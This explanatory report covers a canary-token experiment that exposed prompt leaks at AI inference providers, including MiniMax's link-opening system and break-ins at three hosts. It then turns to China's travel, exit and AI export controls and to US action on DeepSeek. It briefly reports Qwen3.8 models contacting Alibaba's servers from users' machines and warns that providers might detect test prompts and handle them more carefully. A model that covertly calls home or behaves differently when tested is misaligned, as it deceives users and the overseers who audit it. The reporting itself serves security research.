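Dragos made its prompts look like ordinary requests. Each contained a web link that existed nowhere else, a fake login and a key to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty. Some prompts also mentioned private collections of code. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that the researchers sent each secret only once, to a single provider.

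Suppose the researchers sent a prompt through Atlas Cloud on a Monday, with a link in it that ended in a long random code. If someone opened the link on Thursday, Dragos's server would record the time and the visitor's internet address. The researchers could then use the code to look up which prompt had contained the link, along with the model, route and any privacy setting they had used. Because the code was too long and random to guess, the visitor must have got the link, directly or indirectly, from someone with access to that prompt.

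One visit to a link does not show which company on the route leaked it. To narrow that down, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared what happened to the secrets, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarizes Ars Technica's report on the experiment. The team also used clues in error messages and in how servers fetched images to work out which companies' systems the prompts passed through. They mapped about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system they could not identify.

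A canary reveals a leak only if someone opens the link it contains. A company that stored a prompt or trained a model on it without opening the link would leave no trace on Dragos's server, so the experiment measures only the minimum amount of leakage. An opened link also does not always indicate wrongdoing. Dragos recorded large US providers returning to fetch links after a request, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The researchers therefore had to consider when each visit came, where it came from, and what the customer had asked the provider to do with the data.

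### The visits from Singapore

From July to October, somebody opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to MiniMax's models. Moore told Reuters, in the story carried by The Standard, that the visits repeatedly came from an internet connection in Singapore two to three days after the prompt. The model would have finished answering long before then, so it was not opening the links to complete its task.

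Among prompts with an instruction not to collect or store data, the share was about two thirds, so this privacy setting did not stop the visits. The figure does not show that MiniMax singled out private requests, because such a setting can change which host a router chooses, and these prompts may have reached MiniMax's own servers more often.

The most useful evidence came from comparing hosts. Moore found the Singapore pattern only when requests reached MiniMax's cloud, not when other companies ran its open-weight models independently.

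The comparison makes it very unlikely that MiniMax's models themselves caused the visits. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models tried to contact the same server on many users' machines because the behaviour was in their weights. If MiniMax's weights had contained similar behaviour, prompts sent to the independent hosts should also have been followed by visits.

The companies that relayed the prompts are also unlikely sources of the leak. Links sent through different providers led to the same pattern of visits, and those routes all used MiniMax's cloud. A leak at OpenRouter should also have affected prompts it sent to independent hosts.

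However, an intruder inside MiniMax's systems or an outside contractor with access to its traffic could have produced the same pattern. The comparison shows where the links leaked, but not who opened them or why.

It also works only if the researchers know where each request ended up, which even the host may not know. For most of the experiment, Novita's configuration error sent some requests to MiniMax's own API. Anyone who assumed Novita was running the model itself could have wrongly concluded that the visits also happened when the model ran on independent hardware. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* lists Novita, Atlas Cloud and another provider, StreamLake, among the routes prompts took to MiniMax.

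### MiniMax's explanation

MiniMax said in a notice on 24 November that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests forwarded by other companies, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. Some of the requests had carried a zero-retention instruction.

According to the notice, the system recorded only links and internet addresses. MiniMax said it had deleted the links from its logs and switched the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. It found no evidence in the requests it examined that customers' conversations or the models' answers had reached third parties.

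This confirms Dragos's main finding, that MiniMax's own system had stored and used part of what customers sent, even when they had asked for nothing to be stored. MiniMax had little reason to admit this if it was untrue. Atlas Cloud said the explanation fitted its own finding that the visits came after it had forwarded the prompts, although it had an interest in showing that the leak was not on its own systems.

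A security check is a plausible reason for opening the links. Email security services routinely open links to check for malware, and an AI company might want to know whether criminals were using its models to build fraudulent websites. A delay of two or three days makes the check less useful for protecting the customer who sent the link, but MiniMax could have been reviewing links in batches.

Software that collects web pages for training could also have opened the links a few days later. An investigator would need MiniMax's records of what the system did with the pages to tell whether it was collecting them for training. Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax gathered conversations through a shell company is a reason to ask for those records, but not evidence about this system.

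Even a genuine security check could expose confidential material. Many services let anyone with the link to a document read it without a password, so a program that opens the link receives the document, whatever its purpose. Some links also trigger an action or work only once, so a program that opens a password-reset link, for example, might use it up before the customer can.

Dragos's links don't show whether MiniMax kept more of the conversations than it admits. A visit three days later shows that the link was kept that long, but the rest of the prompt might have been deleted or might still be on a server. The thefts of AWS keys that Dragos reported involved other companies. That fits MiniMax's account, but a company could store whole prompts without trying the keys in them.

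### Findings that the security check does not explain

One link that Dragos sent through a US-based provider appeared in a workplace chat 24 days later. Three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes, according to Sentinel Assam's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access*. Moore told Reuters that the chat was on Feishu, ByteDance's messaging platform, and that the link was one of those sent to MiniMax.

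An automatic security check probably wouldn't need three phones. It is much more likely that someone posted the link in a group chat and several people tapped on it. MiniMax's security staff might have been discussing a strange address they had found in their logs. If so, they may have seen only the link, and MiniMax could be right that no conversation reached a third party.

The chat could also have belonged to another company. Many businesses use ByteDance's Feishu, so a link shared there does not suggest that ByteDance received it. MiniMax did not mention the incident in its public statement, but it could probably resolve much of the uncertainty by saying whether its employees posted the link and where they found it.

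The automatic visits appeared to stop on 22 October, four weeks before Dragos published its results. The researchers then noticed attempts to download private code repositories that they had mentioned in their prompts to MiniMax. They could not tell who made the attempts or whether any had succeeded.

MiniMax's explanation does not fit these attempts well. They began after the link checks seemed to have ended, and copying a collection of code differs from opening a web page. MiniMax's statement did not address the attempts.

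Reports differ on how the code appeared in the prompts. UA.News describes links to private code collections, which MiniMax's system could have copied into its logs along with other links. Hackaday describes the names of the collections. If a name alone led to a download attempt, somebody had kept more of the prompt than its web links, which would contradict MiniMax's account of what it recorded.

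The evidence involving Russia is weaker. Dragos detected unusual internet activity from the Moscow region connected with links it had sent to MiniMax, but this did not show that anyone had opened the links from Russia. A name lookup, for example, could leave such a trace. Before a computer opens a web page, it looks up the site's numerical address on a directory server, which can be in a different country.

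Even a confirmed visit from Moscow would show only where the machine was. The person using it could be elsewhere, because people can route their traffic through servers rented abroad. The same is true of the visits from Singapore, but in that case MiniMax has admitted that its own system was opening links. MiniMax's explanation doesn't account for the activity in Moscow, and Dragos has not reported anything connecting that activity to the Russian government.

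### Three other hosts had break-ins

Dragos separately found that attackers had broken into at least three AI hosts, which it did not name. The more detailed accounts do not support Root.cz's short summary, which blames MiniMax for two of the three cases. Those accounts treat the Chinese developer's opening of links as a separate finding, and Dragos has not said that MiniMax was one of the three.

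The thieves behaved very differently from MiniMax's link checker. In the worst case, they stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October and began testing some of them within hours. They used the keys tens of thousands of times, searching for stored files and more passwords. They also tried to switch on AI models in the accounts and to create new users so they could keep their access. Cybernews reported that in November their tools included ARTEX, an AI-driven program for breaking into computer systems.

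Moore also worked out roughly where one host had been losing data. The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model processed them, so the attackers must have copied the requests as they arrived. At two of the hosts, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention instruction.

None of the three hosts knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them. The earliest had begun in mid-July, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the hosts were handling them alongside the test prompts.

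Some resellers leaked prompts without being hacked. One online marketplace, which Dragos did not name, sent each request to the seller with the lowest price. Sellers could read and keep customers' prompts by turning on logging. Dragos later saw people trying the planted logins one at a time, from what looked like home internet connections.

### How Atlas Cloud and OpenRouter responded

Atlas Cloud stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax. It told customers who had used the MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash models to treat any secret they had submitted as exposed, and to replace any passwords and keys they found in their prompts. Replacing these protects accounts from then on but does not recover documents already downloaded. Atlas Cloud also withdrew its own models from OpenRouter while it completed security tests, according to ENTER.CO.

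Many OpenRouter customers could not have readily known whether they were affected. Unless a customer specifies a host, OpenRouter chooses one based on factors such as price and availability, so two requests for the same model can go to different companies. The free version of MiniMax M3 was the sixth most used model on the platform in the week to 6 September 2026, with about 5 trillion tokens, according to 一色's *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*. It is not publicly known how much of that text reached MiniMax's own cloud.

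OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. Each endpoint is one provider's connection for one model, and it must pass OpenRouter's checks to regain the label. The company said it had found no breach of its own systems and had notified all customers who might be affected. An email to customers warned that prompts sent to MiniMax, whether directly or through three other companies, might have been read.

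By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the providers it removed. ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* identify them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but both rely on one report by the technology site BleepingComputer. Network Security Magazine notes that the three companies published accounts of their own incidents, but says the report it summarises does not connect those accounts to the removals.

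| Company | What it disclosed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | The samples dated from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server handling requests for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 and obtained application credentials | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API | 28 May to 11 November |

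The companies that OpenRouter removed may not be the ones whose break-ins Dragos discovered. Novita disclosed a routing mistake, not a break-in. Phala's dates fit the theft of the 200 keys in late October, but Dragos has not named Phala as the host involved.

A customer who used M3 that summer might have had data stolen by the thief at Together AI or leaked by MiniMax's link checker, depending on where the router sent the request.

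OpenRouter now plans to use Dragos's method to test its providers continuously. That should make it harder for a provider to store links or forward requests unnoticed, unless it can recognise the test prompts, in which case it might treat them more carefully than its customers' requests.

### The limits of a Singapore data centre

MiniMax has the data centres that Atlas Cloud chose so that its customers' data would stay out of China. It also has a Singapore subsidiary, Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., which the privacy terms for MiniMax's API name as the operator, according to *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw* (dstreefkerk, 2026).

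This arrangement offers some protection because mainland Chinese authorities cannot directly seize a server in Singapore. Singapore's privacy law also requires companies that send personal data abroad to keep it protected to a comparable standard. The automatic visits came from Singapore, so MiniMax may have done that part of its processing outside mainland China, as Atlas Cloud intended.

An engineer in Beijing may be able to read a log stored in Singapore and paste a line from it into a chat. The link may have reached Feishu this way, though MiniMax has not said how it got there. Chinese authorities could also demand that the parent company hand over data its staff can access from China. Dragos found no sign that they had done so.

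The law only partly protects an Atlas Cloud customer in this position. China's ban on unlawfully sharing users' inputs covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. Singapore's privacy law protects personal data, which would not normally include a company's source code or the password to a shared server. To protect that information, the customer would have to rely mainly on its contract, which was with Atlas Cloud, not MiniMax.

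A host that really ran the model on its own machines would have protected customers from the link checker better than a data centre in Singapore, though customers would still have had to trust that host. Moore advises customers who cannot run a model themselves to deal directly with a major provider, which means fewer companies can read their prompts. Dealing directly with MiniMax would not have helped, because OpenRouter's warning also covered prompts that OpenRouter had sent straight to MiniMax.

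Customers who want to run a model themselves would pay at least $6,950 for a complete machine on Dragos's list. Dragos thinks that for most teams the expense makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

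## What does China do to keep AI knowledge and models from leaving the country?

The CAC's reported inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot concerns other people's information. Other parts of the Chinese government are trying to keep the AI companies' own knowledge and models in the country, starting with the people who build the models and carry much of that knowledge in their heads.

### Permission to travel

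In March 2025, a few weeks after R1 made DeepSeek famous, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going. Some engineers at private companies also had to report foreign trips in advance, though they didn't necessarily need permission, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times.

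By the time of that story, government agencies had begun telling founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. China has long had similar rules for nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, but it had not usually applied them to private firms.

The agencies choose people by how important they think each one is to the country, not simply by seniority or employer. A young researcher who knows how to make a large training run work could be on the list when a more senior manager is not. The detailed criteria and the number of people affected are not public, so engineers cannot easily tell whether they will lose their freedom to travel because of a promotion or a successful project.

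On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the restrictions now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who need approval even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Agencies had already told several people about the requirement and planned to add others over time. It was unclear whether it would apply to the families of everyone on the original list. Relatives who stay in China give a traveller a strong reason to return, which is presumably part of the purpose.

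Both Bloomberg stories rely on unnamed sources, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not answer a request for comment on either. The Information separately reported that some DeepSeek staff had to surrender their passports, according to *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026). That gives the Bloomberg account some support, although the two outlets may have spoken to the same people.

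### What the exit rules say

On 31 July 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, also issued rules on who may leave the country. They took effect on 15 September. Article 4 of the official text, *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (Xinhua, 2026), sets out three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving.

| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | The immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
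| Illegal activity abroad that harms national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after the person returns |
| Breaking export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Ministry of Commerce or another State Council department | No limit stated |

The last ground is the most likely to affect AI companies. Officials need only find that a violation "may" endanger China's technological security, so they can act before any harm occurs. The three-year limit cited in many news reports applies only to the other two grounds.

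Article 6 requires the authorities to tell a banned person the facts, the legal basis and how to appeal. They can withhold this information if sharing it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, worries that officials define national security so broadly that people could lose even these protections, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026).

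Chinese officials say the rules will not affect ordinary travellers. The CAC wrote that they target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, according to Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). Cheng Xiezhong, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, called the rules urgently necessary to protect national security in an article for the justice ministry, summarised in World Journal's *中國公布出境入境規定 危害國安、違反出口管制禁出境* (2026). Neither the CAC nor Cheng addresses Jia's concern about how officials will decide that someone has broken the rules and whether that person can challenge the decision.

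The exit rules do not explain the approvals that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write that the regulation does not create a new system of exit approval. An engineer who has broken no rule should not be barred from leaving on technology grounds, but may still need permission to go abroad on holiday. The authorities may be relying on an older law, in force since 2013, that lets State Council departments stop people from leaving if they might endanger national security.

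### Manus and Meta

The authorities had used exit bans before the new rules existed, in a case involving Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users.

Butterfly Effect, the developer of Manus, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025 and laid off staff in China when it moved to Singapore that summer, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The move followed an investment round led by the US firm Benchmark. The company kept its core technical staff and stopped offering Manus in China.

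Prior writes that the company moved partly to get around US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI. Chinese state media blame Washington for such moves. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* says the US rules led some American funds to demand that the Chinese companies they had invested in leave China altogether. It describes an unnamed maker of AI video tools that closed its Shenzhen company and moved its whole team to the United States. If this is true, US rules meant to hold back Chinese AI also led some of its engineers to move abroad, and Beijing's restrictions are partly a response.

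Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. Reuters put the price at about $2 billion. Chinese regulators began examining the deal in January. In March they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, the Financial Times reported. By April the purchase was complete and Meta had built some of Manus's technology into its own products, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

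On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced that the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks had banned the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. The authorities gave no specific reasons, according to Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows*. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. This is one unnamed person's interpretation, but it fits the timing, since regulators who only wanted to keep the technology from Meta would have done better to act before the companies combined.

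The separation took four months. In June the early investors HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). On 11 August Manus told some users that it would delete any data they had generated since Meta's purchase and gave them 12 days to copy it. It said that regulations in "specific parts of the world" required this, but did not name them. Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again and that its founders would continue to lead it, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the two co-founders may now leave China.

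The order gave the shares back to investors acceptable to Beijing, but it could not undo what Meta's engineers had already learned from Manus. Its effect on other founders may be greater. Although Manus had a Singapore headquarters, a US owner and no business in China, the authorities could still pressure it because two of its founders were in the country. A founder who wants to sell to a foreign company now has to consider where the whole team, and perhaps their families, will be when the deal becomes public.

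Such a move has also become harder to make. Since 1 July 2026, new rules have required Chinese companies investing abroad to comply with controls on the technology, services and data they export as part of the investment, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026). A start-up that opens a Singapore headquarters must therefore check whether it needs permission to take its own code there.

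### Talk of a law against AI theft

In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about restricting access to the country's most advanced models, and were considering whether to use national security law to prosecute people who steal or leak AI technology. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) summarises the report, which described discussions, not a draft law.

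China can already punish people who leak AI companies' secrets abroad. Under Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law, anyone who steals trade secrets for foreigners or illegally provides such secrets to them faces up to five years in prison, or longer in serious cases. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law also widened the definition of espionage to cover data and other material related to national security. To convict someone under Article 219-1, prosecutors must show that the information was secret and commercially valuable, and that the company had taken steps to protect it.

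Leaks of AI methods can be difficult to prosecute, because an engineer can pass on a method in conversation and the company may never have written it down. Treating such leaks as national security offences might make prosecution easier, depending on how broadly the law defined protected AI technology. A broad definition would also make it risky for researchers to discuss ordinary technical matters with foreigners.

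### The October draft controls

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a much more detailed proposal, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the others concern solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the export of the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm. The public could comment until 15 November, and the firm still described the list as a draft on 17 November.

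For large models, the draft restricts the "core technology" of any model that meets one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that core technology includes the weights, important versions saved during training, source code, the model's design, and methods for training it and running it faster. A model is covered if:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it
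- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency

No Chinese model had met the first test by 20 October. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token, so a very large model needs relatively little computing power to train.

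The Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B model shows how large the difference is. Its name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed in training is

calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

By this rule, the model would reach 10²⁶ calculations only after training on about 175 trillion tokens. If all its parameters were active, it would need only about 7 trillion. The model is still covered by the parameter test, as are Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. ChinaTalk notes that a developer could avoid this test by making its next model slightly smaller.

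The top-ten test could cover much smaller models. Because usage counts, a cheap model that became popular on OpenRouter might qualify even if many others were more capable. The draft does not name a ranking organisation, and rankings often differ, so officials have a good deal of freedom to decide which models qualify.

Other restrictions depend on a model's training data. A company could not export a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law, and would need a licence to export one trained on important data. These rules would apply even if the data itself stayed in China, probably because models sometimes repeat parts of their training data and a foreigner with the weights might be able to extract some of it. The draft exempts models whose training data is no more than 0.1% important data, but only if the developer also takes precautions such as preventing the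 model from reproducing the important data. It also exempts important data that anyone can lawfully obtain.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the rule as if a model had to meet both the important-data and size conditions. The law firm treats either one as sufficient, so a model with 2 trillion parameters would be covered even if its training data was harmless. The draft also restricts designs for advanced AI chips and some memory chips, and the technology behind certain highly capable agents.

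The outright bans mostly concern security. They cover AI that generates and alters malicious code, and agents made for highly sensitive settings such as defence and critical infrastructure. Tools that help people find software flaws would need a licence, because both defenders and attackers use them.

### What companies could still share

The Ministry of Commerce says most AI technology will remain free to export. In an explanation reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry distinguishes between letting foreigners use a model and giving them the technology behind it.

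| What a company does with a restricted model | How the draft would treat it |
|---|---|
| Offers it to foreigners through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| Lets customers run a small version on their own devices | Not a technology export |
| Publishes the weights | Export with an automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Export that can get an automatic licence |
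| Installs it on someone else's servers abroad | Export that needs a licence |

The draft would exempt weights and methods that are already public. The ministry says that an automatic licence will let a company export almost as soon as it reports its plans, so the draft would not end open-weight releases. But companies would have to report each major release to the government first, and officials could later withdraw the automatic licence for models they considered too dangerous. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the final list takes effect.

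The draft export controls would not stop foreign competitors from distilling a restricted model through its API, as Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing with Claude. The controls protect the weights and methods, which are harder to reconstruct from a model's answers alone. Chinese developers might try to prevent distillation through their terms of service.

### Registration has already begun

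Although the list of 40 technologies is not yet final, companies have had to register since 16 October before exporting any of them, including exports they had started but not finished. The requirement covers selling a technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad and any deal that puts its Chinese owner under foreign control, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The ministry can add other cases. Companies must say who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price.

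ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that required registration while still a draft, and thinks Beijing is collecting information before deciding what to license. It also sees the rule on foreign control as a direct result of the Manus case. Under the final list, the government could stop a similar sale by refusing a licence, without having to order a buyer to give back a company it already owned.

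Registration is a formality compared with a licence, but each company must judge for itself whether its technology is covered. If a company decides not to register and officials later disagree, they might treat this as a breach of technology trade rules, which is one of the grounds for an exit ban. A cautious executive would probably register any technology that might be covered.

The first reported registrations went quickly. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, as IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports. State media had an interest in reassuring the industry, and the post gives little indication of how officials would treat a larger or more dangerous model. Still, two leading developers published or licensed their technology within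 a week of the announcement, which suggests that the government does not want to end such releases and licensing.

### Chinese developers hold more back

By November, some companies had become more cautious. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote that Alibaba had released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without its weights, so customers could use the full version only through Alibaba. Tencent had made its Hy4 model less capable of cyberattacks before releasing it, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

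Alibaba may have had commercial reasons for keeping its newest model closed. It had already withheld the weights of its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model earlier in 2026, months before the draft appeared. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the most likely reason was Alibaba's cloud business, which earns money when customers run models on its servers. Alibaba then published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max while seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that hosted it. Keeping the newest model closed could be another change in the same strategy. The draft may have influenced the decision, but its proposed terms would have allowed Alibaba to publish the weights with an automatic licence.

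The reductions in cyber abilities fit the draft better, because the ministry proposed to ban exports of AI that generates malicious code. A general-purpose model can also write such code, and its developer might not want to risk officials applying the ban to it. But the companies had other reasons to reduce these abilities. In October the US security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon be capable enough to do real harm. In August, two months before the draft, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after reviewing the model for security risks and warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

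Removing an ability before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A company that runs its own model can still block a hacker's account. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data was cost-effective but would not remove all the risk. Someone with the weights could restore some of what the developer left out by training the model further.

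### Fear of leaks and fear of misuse

The government may have imposed these restrictions to stop foreigners from learning how Chinese companies build their models, or to stop anyone from using the models to cause harm. The same rule can serve both purposes, but some of the measures make sense for only one.

The travel approvals are meant to prevent leaks by keeping engineers in China, but they don't stop a hacker from using a model the engineers have published. The controls on chip designs and on methods for running models faster are also aimed at leaks, because those designs and methods help a competitor much more than a criminal. Making a model worse at cyberattacks protects possible victims but doesn't protect its developer's secrets.

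The controls on weights are harder to classify, because weights both reveal something about how a company built its model and let users remove its safeguards. The controls make more sense if Beijing wants to know who is getting valuable technology while preserving the benefits of open releases than if it mainly wants to prevent misuse. Publishing the weights requires only an automatic licence, although it makes them available to everyone, including criminals. Installing the model on a foreign company's servers also requires a licence, although that company is easier to identify and hold responsible.

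The ministry says that the controls will keep AI under human control and stop malicious groups from using it against critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This emphasis on misuse fits the outright bans well. ChinaTalk instead classes the controls on frontier models, chip designs and computing clusters mainly as intellectual property protection, and those on cyber abilities and sensitive training data mainly as state security. It adds that Xi links the two, having said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

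Analysts outside China also see an economic and diplomatic purpose. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors notes that the list covers industries in which China has a growing lead. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the proposal could be a response to Western governments' own demands for control over key technologies. The Commerce Ministry says the proposal is not aimed at any country.

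### What the restrictions cost

The travel approvals make Chinese AI researchers harder to recruit, because an engineer who needs permission to fly to a job interview is less likely to take the job. The experts in RAND's study considered recruiting insiders one of the most feasible ways to steal AI methods, and US companies can offer Chinese researchers enormous salaries. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that it was hardly surprising for China to want to keep its researchers.

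But a researcher can reveal a secret without leaving China. A foreign company can interview someone by video, and a spy can send a stolen file over the internet. The approvals would not have prevented DeepSeek's database from being open or customers' conversations from reaching Claude. They protect best against permanently losing a person, which usually hurts a company more than losing one idea, because the person can keep having new ones.

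The travel restrictions may also make China less attractive to the people it most wants. Walsh said that China had done very well at bringing AI researchers home in recent years, but that these might now be "one way journeys". A Chinese scientist in California who is thinking of joining DeepSeek has to consider that, after succeeding there, they could need official permission to visit friends abroad, and their children might too. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French investment bank Natixis, argues that restrictions on skilled workers will do more damage than China's tighter controls on money. Companies cannot easily replace an engineer who is barred from travelling abroad, or who refuses a foreign posting for fear of a ban.

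Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, warns that the exit rules and controls on money could reduce confidence and encourage the outflows they are supposed to stop. Investors in AI start-ups have particular reason for concern, because selling to a large US buyer was one of their main ways to make a profit. After Manus, that option has largely gone for companies with Chinese founders and technology.

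Manus, however, raised more than $500 million after leaving Meta, according to NewsX's *MANUS RAISES MORE THAN $500 MLN AFTER UNWINDING META DEAL* (2026), citing a report by The Information. One famous company is a poor test, since a start-up with no product or well-known investors may find it much harder to raise money if it cannot be sold to a foreign buyer. Still, Manus's early investors were willing to buy it back at the price Meta had reportedly paid, which suggests that they expected it to be worth as much without a US owner.

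How much the new rules reduce China's influence depends on how companies and officials use them. Webster argues that open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, helped start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut the high prices of US developers. If Chinese developers keep their best models closed, foreign customers who do not trust them with their prompts will have to share those prompts anyway or use a weaker model.

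Webster predicted in August that Beijing would restrict open releases only if the security risks outweighed these benefits, and that it might require safeguards instead of a ban. The October draft largely fits his prediction. He also suggested that officials had time to wait, because the best Chinese models were thought to be about six months behind the US ones and any serious danger would probably appear in the United States first. Waiting would become riskier as Chinese developers caught up, since they would have fewer warnings from American mistakes and more secrets worth stealing.

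The travel approvals could have a similar timing problem. Bloomberg reported that they might push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. A 25-year-old engineer who has not yet done work important enough to attract the agencies' attention can still leave freely, but could lose that freedom after doing such work.

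## How has the United States responded to Chinese AI companies' handling of data and models?

US officials complain that Chinese AI companies cannot keep users' information safe, especially from the Chinese government, and that they copy American models through distillation, which means training on the answers of models such as Claude. These complaints often concern the same companies, but they have different victims and need different evidence. Either problem can occur without the other, since a developer that built its model entirely by itself could still leave its database open.

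By early December 2026, worries about data had led to a binding order against DeepSeek. The accusations of copying had led to threats of sanctions and a bill in Congress, but no penalties.

### Removing DeepSeek from government computers

In the summer of 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already used. *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (IBTimes UK, 2026) dates the order to 24 July, while *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (CyberScoop) dates the letter from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin to 26 June. The government published the order only in October. By then, several agencies and states, including the Navy and New York, had banned DeepSeek themselves, according to *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (The Straits Times).

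Mullin's main reason was that DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, where the government can demand it. Federal employees or contractors might type sensitive information into a prompt, and Chinese officials could combine it with public data to produce "actionable intelligence". European regulators had made much the same argument. Like them, Mullin described a risk, not a known case of Chinese officials reading a user's prompts. CyberScoop notes that some of the privacy concerns also apply to US models.

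The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. The argument about Chinese servers is much weaker for these products, because an American contractor can run the published weights on its own machines. DHS warned that the models themselves might contain malware or security flaws, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the weights.

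Qwen3.8's attempts to contact Alibaba's servers are a better reason to be careful with Chinese model weights, but the order does not cover Qwen. An agency could therefore obey the order by replacing DeepSeek with another Chinese model. In September a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story carried by Hindustan Times.

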